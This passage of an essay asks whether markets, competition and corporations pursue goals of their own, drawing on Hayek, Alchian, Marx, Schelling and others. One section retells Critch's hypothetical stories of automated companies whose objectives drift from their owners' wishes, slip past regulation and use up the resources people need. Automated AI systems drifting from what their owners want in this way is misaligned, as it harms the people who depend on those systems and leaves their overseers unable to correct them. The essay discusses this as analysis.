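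In these models the traders either have fixed beliefs or appear only as a stream of orders. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, let the traders learn, some by Bayes' rule and others by no-regret algorithms, and asked who keeps their money. They found that a trader survives if and only if their regret stays within a fixed constant of every rival's. Because wealth compounds, a trader whose regret exceeds a rival's by ln T after T rounds has only 1/T of their original wealth relative to that rival. So a no-regret learner whose regret grows only logarithmically, which is very good by the usual standard, still loses almost everything to a Bayesian who has the true model among a finite set of hypotheses.

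But a Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time if the true model is missing from the set they consider, or if they make tiny random errors in weighing new data against old. The no-regret learner then ends up with the money. A single change in the environment can have a similar effect.

The information in a market's price therefore depends on who has been trading. While conditions are stable, money flows to whoever has the right model, and the price becomes very accurate. If conditions then change, the traders who understand the new situation may have little money left. If they hold a millionth of the wealth, the bound for Kelly bettors implies that the market's loss could exceed theirs by up to ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, before the price adjusts. If they have left the market, there is no such limit.

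### Beliefs without desires

In Ana and Ben's market, the price represents how likely the event is. It responds to evidence as a rational belief should, and it combines the traders' opinions, which neither of them has done. This makes it a good candidate for List's first condition for agency, a representation of how things are.

A goal is much harder to find. If traders bet on whether a hurricane will strike New York, a price of 0.667 does not cause any action to bring about or prevent the strike. Each trader wants to get richer, but the market as a whole cannot be trying to get richer, since Ben loses every dollar that Ana gains. Accuracy is the market's objective only in the loose sense that the price keeps adjusting towards the true frequency. Tracking the truth is the function of beliefs, and an agent also needs something that turns its beliefs into action. List's tea drinker, for example,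 has to want tea, as well as believe there is some in the kitchen, before going there to get it.

The tin market is a harder case because the price moves tin around as if the market were pursuing a balance between supply and demand. A follower of Hayek can reply that this balance serves whatever people want. If people stopped liking tinned food, the same mechanism would shrink the industry just as smoothly, and the price would do nothing to make them like it again. Tin companies might advertise to win them back, but they would be pursuing their own goals rather than the market's. A critic might still say that the market's desires are those of its buyers, weighted by spending power. Whether these add up to anything like one agent's preferences depends partly on how wealth is distributed, which prices do not show.

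### Social technologies or a planetary intelligence

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend Hayek's view to bureaucracies, elections and AI. They argue that all of these compress what many people know and want into summaries that others can use, such as a price, an election result or a figure for gross domestic product. The summaries are lossy, meaning they leave out details that nobody can recover from them. These omissions can do harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Prices also leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless a state adds it, for instance through a tax.

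On this account, large AI models are summaries too, of the text and images people produced. Only people and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and form new goals, which social technologies then pass along. Farrell and colleagues think we mistake such systems for agents because stories have always used invented characters to convey information. They call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

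In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies "lack anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality". They describe prices and official statistics as "coarse-grainings", simplified representations of something complex. Macaques produce one by exchanging signals of submission, which add up to a rough ranking of who would win a fight and save each animal from remembering every encounter. Societies of millions need impersonal equivalents because, as the social scientist Herbert Simon stressed, each person can process very little information.

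Coarse-graining alone doesn't show that markets and societies want nothing. Farrell and Shalizi say that no organism grasps its environment in full detail, so brains rely on coarse-grainings too, and brains belong to agents. List would say that a ministry with targets, a budget and a duty to answer for its record has goals, even if its statistics leave out a lot of detail. The case that markets want nothing is stronger, because they lack those arrangements.

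This account has dated quickly for AI models. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models simply sample and generate text and images. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reported that an internal research model had discovered a solution to a well-known problem in logic. The solution refuted a hypothesis that most specialists believed, so it is hard to see as a summary of what people had already written. It shows that a system can start from other people's information and end with something none of them knew, which Hayek also believed about prices, though it does not show that the model wants anything.

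The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) is bolder, and starts his essay *Cognitive Mercantilism* from the idea that market capitalism is "the first planetary intelligence". The essay goes on to compare fears about AI with the mercantilist belief that wealth is a fixed stock to be hoarded. His disagreement with Farrell and Shalizi may be smaller than it sounds. They adopt the economic historian Brad DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence" for human beings who pool their knowledge through markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Rao's phrase ascribes the intelligence to the market rather than to the people, but if intelligence means the ability to solve problems, neither phrase implies that the market wants anything.

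Hayek took people's ends as given, but Rao's essay gives an example of the market helping to create them. Drawing on the historian Joyce Appleby, Rao describes how trade gave ordinary Britons a taste for tobacco, tea, sugar and Indian cottons. Before the Industrial Revolution, they increased their working year from about 250 days to 300, partly by choice, to buy such goods. The people still held these wants, not the market. But if markets shape wants as well as serve them, we can't assume that an economy serves people well just because it gives them what they want.

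### Can a market find the answer?

Hayek wrote that the price system brings about a solution that a single mind with all the information might have reached. Economists usually take that solution to be a general equilibrium, a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and supply equals demand for every good. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such prices exist under fairly broad conditions, but their proof gives no practical way of finding them.

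The task appears to be very hard. In a related puzzle, an enormous number of points are joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. You start at a point with an arrow out but none in. Following the arrows never leads back to a visited point, so the path must end somewhere. But it may be extremely long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou used this puzzle to define a class of problems called PPAD. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all the others.

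Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete. In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues proved the same for market equilibrium, even when buyers have quite simple preferences. This suggests an argument against crediting markets with Hayek's solution:

1. A market consists of people exchanging messages and goods, and a computer could simulate it without an enormous loss of speed.
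2. If markets always reached equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria.
3. There is probably no such algorithm.
4. So markets probably do not always reach equilibrium quickly.

The third step is a conjecture, and several conjectures about the difficulty of problems were refuted in October 2026. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which is slightly slower than n. An algorithm from Anthropic also refuted it.

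The PPAD-completeness results still hold, because their proofs only translate one problem into another and do not use the hypothesis. The belief that PPAD-complete problems are hard is a separate conjecture. It would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, but the new algorithms are far from showing this. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithms offer nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, or for NP problems in general.

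Some other results about equilibria did rely on the hypothesis. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein showed that a fast method for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with nearly the highest possible total payoff would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(√n) steps, which the hypothesis ruled out. That reason for thinking the search is hard is gone, but the new algorithms are far slower than 2^(√n), so a weaker assumption could replace the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests assuming that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. Any c above one half would be enough to rule out a fast method for the equilibrium search.

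Gasarch also describes how two other conjectures were disproved that month. One was that no algorithm could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. This doesn't directly affect PPAD, since computers could already solve that problem fairly quickly. But a main reason to believe these conjectures was that many people had looked for better algorithms and failed. The same is true of PPAD, so the third step deserves somewhat less confidence than it did a year earlier.

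Even if the third step is right, the conclusion applies only to the worst cases. Fast methods exist for markets in which a rise in one good's price never reduces the demand for another, and in the Kelly bettors' market the equilibrium price is a weighted average. Real economies are more complicated, since more expensive petrol, for example, reduces the demand for cars. But nobody has shown that real economies are among the hardest cases.

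Hayek thought that market adjustments were probably never perfect in the economist's sense, and that it was remarkable enough for tens of thousands of people to use less tin without an order from anyone. The hardness results do not contradict that claim, but they count against the stronger claim that competition can be relied on to reach equilibrium, and so against applying theorems about the efficiency of equilibrium to real markets. The results fit better with Simon's picture, in which people who cannot work out the best arrangement settle for one that is good enough, and prices help them find it.

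## The view that competition gives economies goals nobody chose

Competition affects which firms exist as well as what they charge. A company that keeps losing money closes, whatever its owners wanted, and the surviving companies come to resemble one another in ways none of them planned. Some writers conclude that an economy pursues profit or growth much as a plant grows towards light, without anyone in it having to want either. The economists who worked out the mechanism in the 1950s drew milder conclusions.

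### Lucky travellers and sunny leaves

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that real managers cannot simply pick the most profitable action, as textbook firms do, because they do not know what each action will earn. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss, and the goal of maximising profit does not determine which to choose. Alchian therefore asked how an industry would behave if nobody in it had any foresight.

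Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road. Those drivers were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic shifts there, although no driver has changed route.

Alchian then put some purpose back into the model. The full account goes like this:

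1. Firms use different methods, by design or by accident.
2. Firms that take in more than they spend survive and can expand. The others shrink or close.
3. Managers copy whatever the successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard mark-up or advertising budget. They copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements.
4. After many rounds, most firms use methods that suit the conditions, even if no manager knows why the methods work.

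In Alchian's account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. He argued that firms need positive profits to survive, not maximum ones, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A firm also cannot count on finding the best method by trial and error. It may get stuck like a near-sighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock and never reaches the top of the heap.

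Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went further and argued that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable output. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which lie roughly where they would if each one had worked out how to catch the most sunlight, although leaves work out nothing. A business whose habits happen to match the most profitable choice prospers and expands, while others lose resources. Friedman therefore thought it mattered little if businessmen denied calculating this way, and that asking them was about as useful as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives.

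Friedman's conclusion, unlike Alchian's, requires that some firms try the best method, or something near it, and that conditions stay the same long enough for it to spread. Alchian doubted both. Yet mainstream economists treasure his 1950 paper as a defence of maximisation, while evolutionary economists hail it as a revival of their approach, according to *One analogy can hide another* (Levallois, 2009).

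Friedman also gave a case in which a simple model of competition fails. During the Second World War, the US government capped cigarette prices while costs rose. Perfectly competitive firms would have cut production, but the cigarette companies produced substantially more. Friedman suggested that they wanted to protect their brands and market shares, and that a tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost to the government. This could still count as maximising returns over a longer period. But if cutting output and raising it can both count as maximising, the claim that firms maximise returns predicts little until someone specifies the period and the constraints.

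### An industry that changes although its firms do not

Alchian's business example is a rise in wages. Every employer might truthfully say that the rise did not change how they staff their machines. Yet firms with fewer workers per machine now have lower costs, so they are more likely to survive and grow, and the industry's average number of workers per machine falls.

Suppose one kind of firm uses ten workers per machine and another uses four, and the second kind starts with a tenth of the machines. After the wage rise, the first kind adds 2 per cent to its machines each year and the second adds 8 per cent.

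| Year | Share of machines in four-worker firms | Average workers per machine | Growth of the industry that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.4 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 26% | 8.4 | 3.6% |
| 40 | 52% | 6.9 | 5.1% |
| 80 | 91% | 4.5 | 7.5% |

Biologists call the rule behind the table a replicator equation. If a type has share s and grows at rate g, and the whole industry grows at rate ḡ, next year's share is

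s × (1 + g) / (1 + ḡ).

In the first year, this comes to 0.10 × 1.08 / 1.026, or about 10.5 per cent. No firm changed its methods, but someone who saw only the totals might think the industry had discovered how to grow faster and was steadily shedding labour to do so.

With two types, the yearly change in share is s(1 − s) times the difference between their growth rates, divided by 1 + ḡ. The change is therefore slow while the faster-growing type is rare, fastest when the two types have about equal shares, and slow again when the other type is nearly gone. By year 200, the ten-worker firms would own about 0.01 per cent of the machines. If wages then collapsed, almost no firms would still use the methods that now suited the industry, unless somebody reinvented them. Prediction markets have the same weakness when the traders who understand a new situation have already lost their money.

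The example leaves out imitation, which would speed up the process, and assumes that the gap in growth lasts for decades. How strongly selection acts on real firms is an empirical question.

### Capital, Moloch and slow machines

Karl Marx had already argued in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) that capital has to grow. A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread is finished once she has the bread. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 ends up with more of what he started with, so he has no natural stopping point. Marx wrote the first sequence as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity, and the second as M–C–M′, where M′ is larger than M. He called value in the second sequence an "automatic subject", which grows as it changes from money into goods and back, and he described the capitalist as merely capital personified.

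Although this language makes capital sound like an agent, Marx explains what drives individual capitalists by competition. A manufacturer who does not expand falls behind rivals who produce on a larger scale and more cheaply, so he has to accumulate to keep what he has. Alchian's mechanism does not imply this, since a firm that covers its costs can survive without growing. Marx's argument works only if the firms that grow lower prices until the others lose money. That is plausible for cotton mills, because a bigger plant spins more cheaply, but much less plausible for barbers, who gain little from a bigger shop.

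The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander generalised the idea beyond capitalism in the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses Moloch, a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates the results. In one example, rats on an island compose great works of art until their numbers outgrow the food. A sect that abandons art to spend more time foraging then loses fewer of its young. After some generations no rat makes art, and any that try to revive it die out. Alexander argues that when people compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing another, those who make the sacrifice displace the rest. Everyone then ends up about as competitive as before, but without the thing they gave up.

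Alexander's essay combines two mechanisms. The rats are an example of selection, but the essay also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate this, yet nobody can safely be the first to stop. The system can continue without selection because the same people can remain in place, each reacting sensibly to what the others will do. A binding agreement would free the citizens at once, but it would help the rats only if they could also enforce it against every new sect that preferred foraging.

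Alexander accepts that competition often serves people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans has to grow coffee they like and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. But if it finds a pesticide that raises yields and secretly makes customers ill, it can profit at their expense. If a machine can pick the coffee more cheaply, profit no longer depends on the workers either. Besides the need to please customers and workers, Alexander lists three things that limit harmful competition: spare resources, physical limits and coordination, for instance through governments.

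*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are entirely selfish, and that a good deal would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. This is more convincing for the electric shock example than for the rat example, because a few citizens willing to take risks for others might start a revolt, but kindness does not help a rat get food. Even under selection, though, the size of the sacrifice matters. If two firms start at the same size, and the considerate one grows at 4 per cent a year and the ruthless one at 5, the considerate firm takes about 72 years to fall to half its rival's size, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law.

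Alexander did not think that Moloch existed. He found the demon useful because imagining a single agent in charge shows how little the system resembles one. The novelist Charles Stross was less cautious in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk from December 2017, and called corporations "very old, very slow" artificial intelligences. Each has an overt goal, such as making electric cars, beer or life insurance policies. But all of them, Stross argued, share the implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company without money goes bust or is taken over by a larger one. They usually make money by pursuing their overt goal, but sometimes they manipulate their surroundings so that the money comes anyway. A company can replace its employees, and it can also replace a chief executive who damages it.

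Stross's comparison of revenue to breathing shows a weakness in the argument. Mammals die if they stop breathing, but breathing is not their purpose, and few of them try to breathe as much as possible. Similarly, a company that needs some revenue can still pursue other things. To show that this need gives companies the goal of maximising revenue, Stross would have to show that competition leaves them no room for other goals. Alchian's example of loafing runners is a reason to doubt that this is always true.

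Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made the reverse comparison in an essay the same month. Elon Musk had warned of an artificial intelligence that is told to pick strawberries and ends up destroying civilisation to grow more of them. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave this way, and that their owners had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", as Salon's *Ted Chiang examines how Silicon Valley has become its own worst nightmare* (2017) reports. On this view, such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether more strawberries are worth having. The people in a company have that ability, so Chiang's argument also needs a reason why they don't use it, or why it makes no difference when they do. Competition could be that reason, if firms that listened to their doubters lost business to firms that didn't.

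### Processes that no one steers

AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives the most careful version of the claim in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His first example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up.

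Critch then tells a story about companies that adopt software to do their managers' work. Companies that adopt it negotiate and produce faster, so the rest have to follow. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with one another, in what Critch calls a production web. They keep supplying people with cheap goods, but nobody can tell what they are optimising for, and in the end they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, the banks automate as well, and countries that regulate strictly fall behind those that don't. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure to produce works like a control loop that removes slow methods, regardless of who uses them.

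Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the idea, adds that the structure of a market explains such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. He finds it more useful to ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. Making one company more responsible would not help if another took its place, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the companies.

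The disaster in Critch's stories requires more than competition. Either the automated companies' objectives must have drifted from what their owners want, or governments must have failed to restrain the companies, and the stories include both. If every company faithfully served its shareholders, and the law made each one pay for the harm it did to everyone else, the companies could compete just as hard without using up the air their shareholders breathe. Critch also declines to call these processes agents, arguing that the term would cause more confusion than it is worth. A control loop that keeps pushing towards more production can be said to have an objective, but Critch does not attribute beliefs to it.

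### Profit, growth or persistence

These writers disagree about what the unchosen objective is. For Friedman it is maximising returns, for Marx it is the growth of capital, and Stross variously names shareholder returns, revenue and staying in business. These objectives can conflict. A shop that sold ten-dollar notes for nine dollars would have enormous revenue, but it would lose money on every sale and eventually go bankrupt.

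The goal that competition gives an economy could be at least three things: the profit of each firm, the growth of capital as a whole, or the persistence of the system. These goals can favour different choices. Suppose a New York food distributor has $10 million to spare. It can pay the money to its owners, who could earn 8 per cent on it elsewhere but would spend it on holidays. It can build a warehouse that earns 5 per cent. Or it can store two extra weeks of food, which earns nothing but would keep shops open after a storm.

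| Objective | Best use of the $10 million | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the firm | Pay the owners | The warehouse earns less than the owners could get elsewhere |
| Growth of capital | Build the warehouse | The owners would spend the money instead of investing it |
| Persistence of the food supply | Store the food | The city could eat while the trucks were delayed |

The objectives of profit and growth would agree if the owners were going to reinvest the money at 8 per cent. When they differ, selection can favour growth. For example, half of an industry's capital might belong to firms that earn 12 per cent a year and pay out most of it, so that they grow by 3 per cent, while the other half belongs to firms that earn 8 per cent and reinvest it all. After 40 years the less profitable firms would own 87 per cent of the capital, and the industry's average return would have fallen from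 10 per cent to 8.5. Outside investors could reverse this by putting new money into the more profitable firms, so the result depends on how easily capital moves between firms.

Investors can also make managers pursue growth for the sake of the share price. Salon (2026), discussing technology bubbles, explained that a share is a claim on future earnings, so investors value a company much less once it stops growing. If they require a return of 8 per cent, a share that will pay a dollar a year forever is worth 1/0.08, or $12.50. If they expect the dividend to grow by 5 per cent a year, it is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.05), or about $33. A company that runs out of new customers therefore has a strong reason to promise a new product, whether or not the product is ready. Here shareholders want growth because it makes them richer, and they could easily say so.

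The persistence of the whole system has the weakest support of the three. Competition rewards distributors that keep little stock, as long as the storms are rare, and if New York's food runs out, there is no rival New York to replace it. The system can also persist without any particular firm lasting. Stross notes that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, while corporations as a kind of organisation have flourished.

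### Does the law require companies to maximise profit?

Stross described Musk's companies as built to maximise the return to shareholders, and people often add that company law obliges directors to do this. In the United States they usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. But it let Ford go ahead with a new plant, saying that judges are not business experts.

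The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued that the court's remark about purpose is not binding, because the court did not need it to decide the case, which was about how a controlling shareholder had treated minority shareholders. Lawyers who share this view also point to the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. A board that raises wages can say that contented staff will benefit the company in the long run, and a court will rarely ask for proof. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court wrote that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else.

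Other lawyers think the duty is real but hard to enforce. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors who decide to sell control of a company for cash must seek the best price for its shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted to protect the site's community culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit company may not openly reject the aim of increasing its value to shareholders. Leo Strine, then the state's chief justice, argued in 2015 that directors may look after workers or neighbours only as a means to shareholders' welfare. So the two sides disagree more about what directors must aim for than about how often a court will overrule them.

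A legal duty would also be a different explanation from competition, because judges and legislators would have chosen the goal and could change it. Many American states already let companies register as benefit corporations, whose directors have to weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders. But selection still acts on these companies. One that pays higher wages has to get the money from customers, greater efficiency or owners who will accept a lower return.

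## The view that only individuals have goals

Marx called capital an automatic subject, but when he explained why it grows, he described manufacturers who had to expand or lose to cheaper rivals. Methodological individualists think this account of the manufacturers is the whole explanation. They explain a social outcome by showing how people's actions produced it, and they explain those actions by citing the people's beliefs and aims. In their view, saying that the economy wanted the outcome adds nothing unless someone can identify who wanted it.

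### Weber's reason for starting with people

The sociologist Max Weber stated the doctrine in *Economy and Society* (1922). He wrote that sociologists must treat bodies such as states and companies as the results of what particular people do, "since these alone can be treated as agents" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*). He did not object to everyday talk of states making plans or companies suffering losses.

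Weber held this view because he thought we can understand people in a way we cannot understand anything else in science. Apologising for a cough is an action, because the person has a motive we can grasp, while the cough itself is only behaviour. Hayek later made the same point about prices. An economist might find that the price of wheat always moves with the date of the first frost and still not understand why. The link makes sense once we see that an early frost leaves farmers with less wheat to sell, so buyers compete harder for it.

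The doctrine doesn't require people to be selfish or formed independently of others. Hobbes proposed considering men as if they had sprung up like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to one another. But in Weber's version, people can get many of their aims from their families, churches and employers, as long as each aim belongs to an individual.

The philosopher Karl Popper and his student J.W.N. Watkins made individualism famous among philosophers, but in a form that is harder to defend. Watkins called an explanation "half-way" if it only linked one social fact to another, such as inflation to unemployment, and "rock-bottom" if it explained social facts in terms of individuals. But Popper held that the social and natural sciences share the same method of looking for causes and testing predictions. If so, understanding people's motives has no special importance, and it is unclear why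 a half-way explanation that predicts well should count as unfinished.

### Hayek's two positions

Hayek thought that only individuals have goals, but also that markets process information. These positions are compatible because a system can combine information without having goals of its own. In his example, the users of tin respond only to the price they pay. Hayek thought economists overlooked this when they reasoned only about totals such as the inflation rate, which hardly anyone acts on. To see what prices do for people, we have to look at the economy from each person's position.

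His example of a forest path shows how an orderly result can come about this way. The first walker takes the easiest route through the undergrowth and flattens it slightly. That makes the route easier for the next walker, who is more likely to choose it. Eventually a path forms, although each walker only wanted to get through the wood.

Hayek's later work relied more on evolutionary explanations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a tacit retreat from individualism. Such an explanation can attribute a custom's survival to effects that its followers never think about, so their reasons for following it may explain very little about why it survives.

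### Elster's test

Many social scientists have explained institutions by their benefits. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, and Marx's claim that the state serves the ruling class. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that Marxist explanations of this kind assume "a purpose without a purposive actor".

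Jon Elster's objection is that a cause comes before its effect, but an institution's benefits come after the institution. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), he argues that a benefit can still explain why a practice continues, if someone can show how the benefit on one occasion makes the practice more likely on the next. For example, an infant first cries because it is in pain. If crying brings its parents, it may cry more often, and their attention then helps explain the later crying, but not the first cry.

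Elster's best social example comes from Eilert Sundt, a Norwegian minister and sociologist who learned of Darwin's theory on a visit to England in 1862 and applied it to boats. Sundt observed that even a skilled builder never makes two boats exactly alike. When sailors notice that one handles better, they recommend copying it. Hull shapes that improve handling therefore become more common, so the benefit explains the design even if no builder foresaw it.

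Another claim is that capitalists maintain a "reserve army of the unemployed" because unemployment keeps wages down. Even if it does, and employers as a class benefit, that benefit could explain the unemployment only if individual employers stopped hiring while another worker would still be profitable.

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 employers have 100 workers each. Hiring one more worker would earn an employer £20 a week after wages, but the extra demand for labour would raise everyone's weekly wage by a twentieth of a penny. Across 100,000 workers that comes to £50, so employers as a class would lose £30 a week. But the employer who hires pays only 5 pence of the £50 and ends up £19.95 better off. The benefit to the class gives no single employer a reason to hold back, so there is no feedback loop from the benefit to employers' behaviour, and the benefit can't explain restraint in hiring.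 A cartel that fined its members for hiring would create that loop, but the purpose would then belong to its members.

Elster used the same reasoning against Marxist hopes for a revolution. Even workers who were sure they would be better off under communism might stay at home and let others take the risks.

Elster also rejects the idea that blood feuds exist because they keep populations at a sustainable size. Feuds might have that effect by accident, and he would treat the explanation as invalid until someone describes the feedback loop through which the effect keeps feuds going. This rule is strict, since a loop can exist before anyone discovers it. But almost any lasting institution benefits somebody, so without the rule it would be too easy to find a purpose for all of them.

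### Schelling's checkerboard

Individualists also need to explain why some outcomes look intended when nobody intended them. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling used a game played with coins on a sheet of paper to show how this can happen.

1. Scatter 138 counters of two kinds, in roughly equal numbers, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. This leaves 70 squares empty.
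2. Look at the squares around each counter, of which there are eight unless it is at the edge. The counter stays if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind.
3. Otherwise, move it to the nearest empty square where at least half would be.
4. Repeat until no counter needs to move.

At the start, 43 counters had to move. Their moves left some of the others with too few neighbours of their own kind, so those had to move too. In one run, the board changed as follows.

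| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Like neighbours of the first kind | 53% | about 83% |
| Like neighbours of the second kind | 46% | about 80% |
| Counters with no unlike neighbours | about 10% | about 40% |

When Schelling moved the counters in a different order from the same start, two-thirds of them ended up with no unlike neighbours.

No counter needs more than half of its neighbours to be of its own kind, though someone who saw only the final board might think that the two kinds wanted to live apart or that a planner had separated them. We can also show that the system is not aiming at segregation. Suppose the two kinds alternate around a ring, and each counter's neighbours are the four nearest on each side. Every counter then has four like neighbours out of eight, so none moves and the ring stays perfectly mixed. If segregation were the system's objective, it would not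 stop there.

Schelling's result is weaker than the claim often made for it, that very mild preferences produce extreme segregation. When the model's rule required only about a third of a counter's neighbours to be like it, the counters ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When the rule required half, the ratio was more than four to one.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of the rule. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 versions of the model and finds only three classes of behaviour, which differ in how many phase transitions they have. A phase transition is a sharp change in the overall pattern as some quantity, such as the share of like neighbours required, gradually changes. Schelling's original rule works poorly when that share is very high, because too few squares meet the requirement.

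Schelling warned that we usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. In one variant, the counters had no minimum ratio of like to unlike neighbours to meet, yet more than 75 per cent of their neighbours were still like them. So segregation in a city is not proof that its residents, or the city itself, wanted it.

The model doesn't show how American cities became segregated, either. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and accepted that both might matter more than the process he studied. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Schelling's model is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a striking social pattern can arise without a purpose.

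### Group facts that individuals cannot replace

Some critics accept that social facts depend wholly on individuals but deny that we can explain everything at the level of individuals. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, which means that two societies could not differ unless some of the people in them, or their relations, differed too. *Methodological individualism* (2008) describes supervenience as less restrictive than reductionism, which requires us to derive theories about society from statements about individuals.

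List and Kai Spiekermann (2013) give three conditions under which an explanation has to stay at the group level, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The system must be describable at both the individual and the group level. So many different arrangements of individuals must be able to produce the same group-level property that it can't be redefined in terms of individuals. And the property must have the same effect whichever arrangement produced it. Their example is the hypothesis that democracies do not fight one another because their institutions favour compromise. Voters, parties and courts can produce such institutions in many ways, so an account of the individuals in any one country would leave out what democracies have in common.

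Research on crime gives another reason to accept group-level explanations. Violent crime in the United States fell steeply in the 1990s. New York and San Francisco policed their streets very differently but had similar declines, which counts against policing as the main cause. If crime fell because there were fewer young men, learning this would be a real discovery, even if nobody knew what any of the criminals had been thinking.

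Individualists can accept much of this. Bulle and Di Iorio, in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, reply that their tradition always allowed explanations to mention institutions. Elster lets social scientists refer to firms and nations as "harmless shorthand", or as a second-best approach when they lack better data. But this shorthand can mislead. The economist Alan Kirman argued that a whole population's choices may not match those of any single rational person.

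But even if we need group-level causes to explain some events, it doesn't follow that groups have goals. For example, we can explain peace between democracies by their institutions without supposing that democracies as a class want peace.

### Why stop at people?

If a court has no beliefs of its own because it consists of judges, a judge seems to have none either, because a judge's brain consists of neurons. *Methodological individualism* draws a parallel between reducing society to individuals and reducing mental states to neurophysiology. An individualist who accepts the first reduction and rejects the second has to explain how they differ.

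Weber could answer that people are where we find motives we can understand. Popper could not, since he gave understanding no special role. Individualists can also point out that replacing the court's aims with its judges' aims still leaves aims in the explanation, while replacing a judge's aims with facts about neurons, which have no aims, would remove them altogether.

This is a good reason not to carry the reduction further down, but it doesn't show that we can do without the court's aims. The court in the contract case can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject. On List's argument, whether it has aims depends on how well we can explain its conduct without them. The fact that it consists of people can't settle whether it has aims, just as the fact that people consist of neurons doesn't settle whether they have goals.

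Explanations do not always end with people's intentions, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses evidence that step-parents are far more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. Almost everyone who looks after children feels anger at times, so anger does not explain the difference. The cause may be involuntary reactions to a child that adults cannot put into words.

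### When selection supplies the loop

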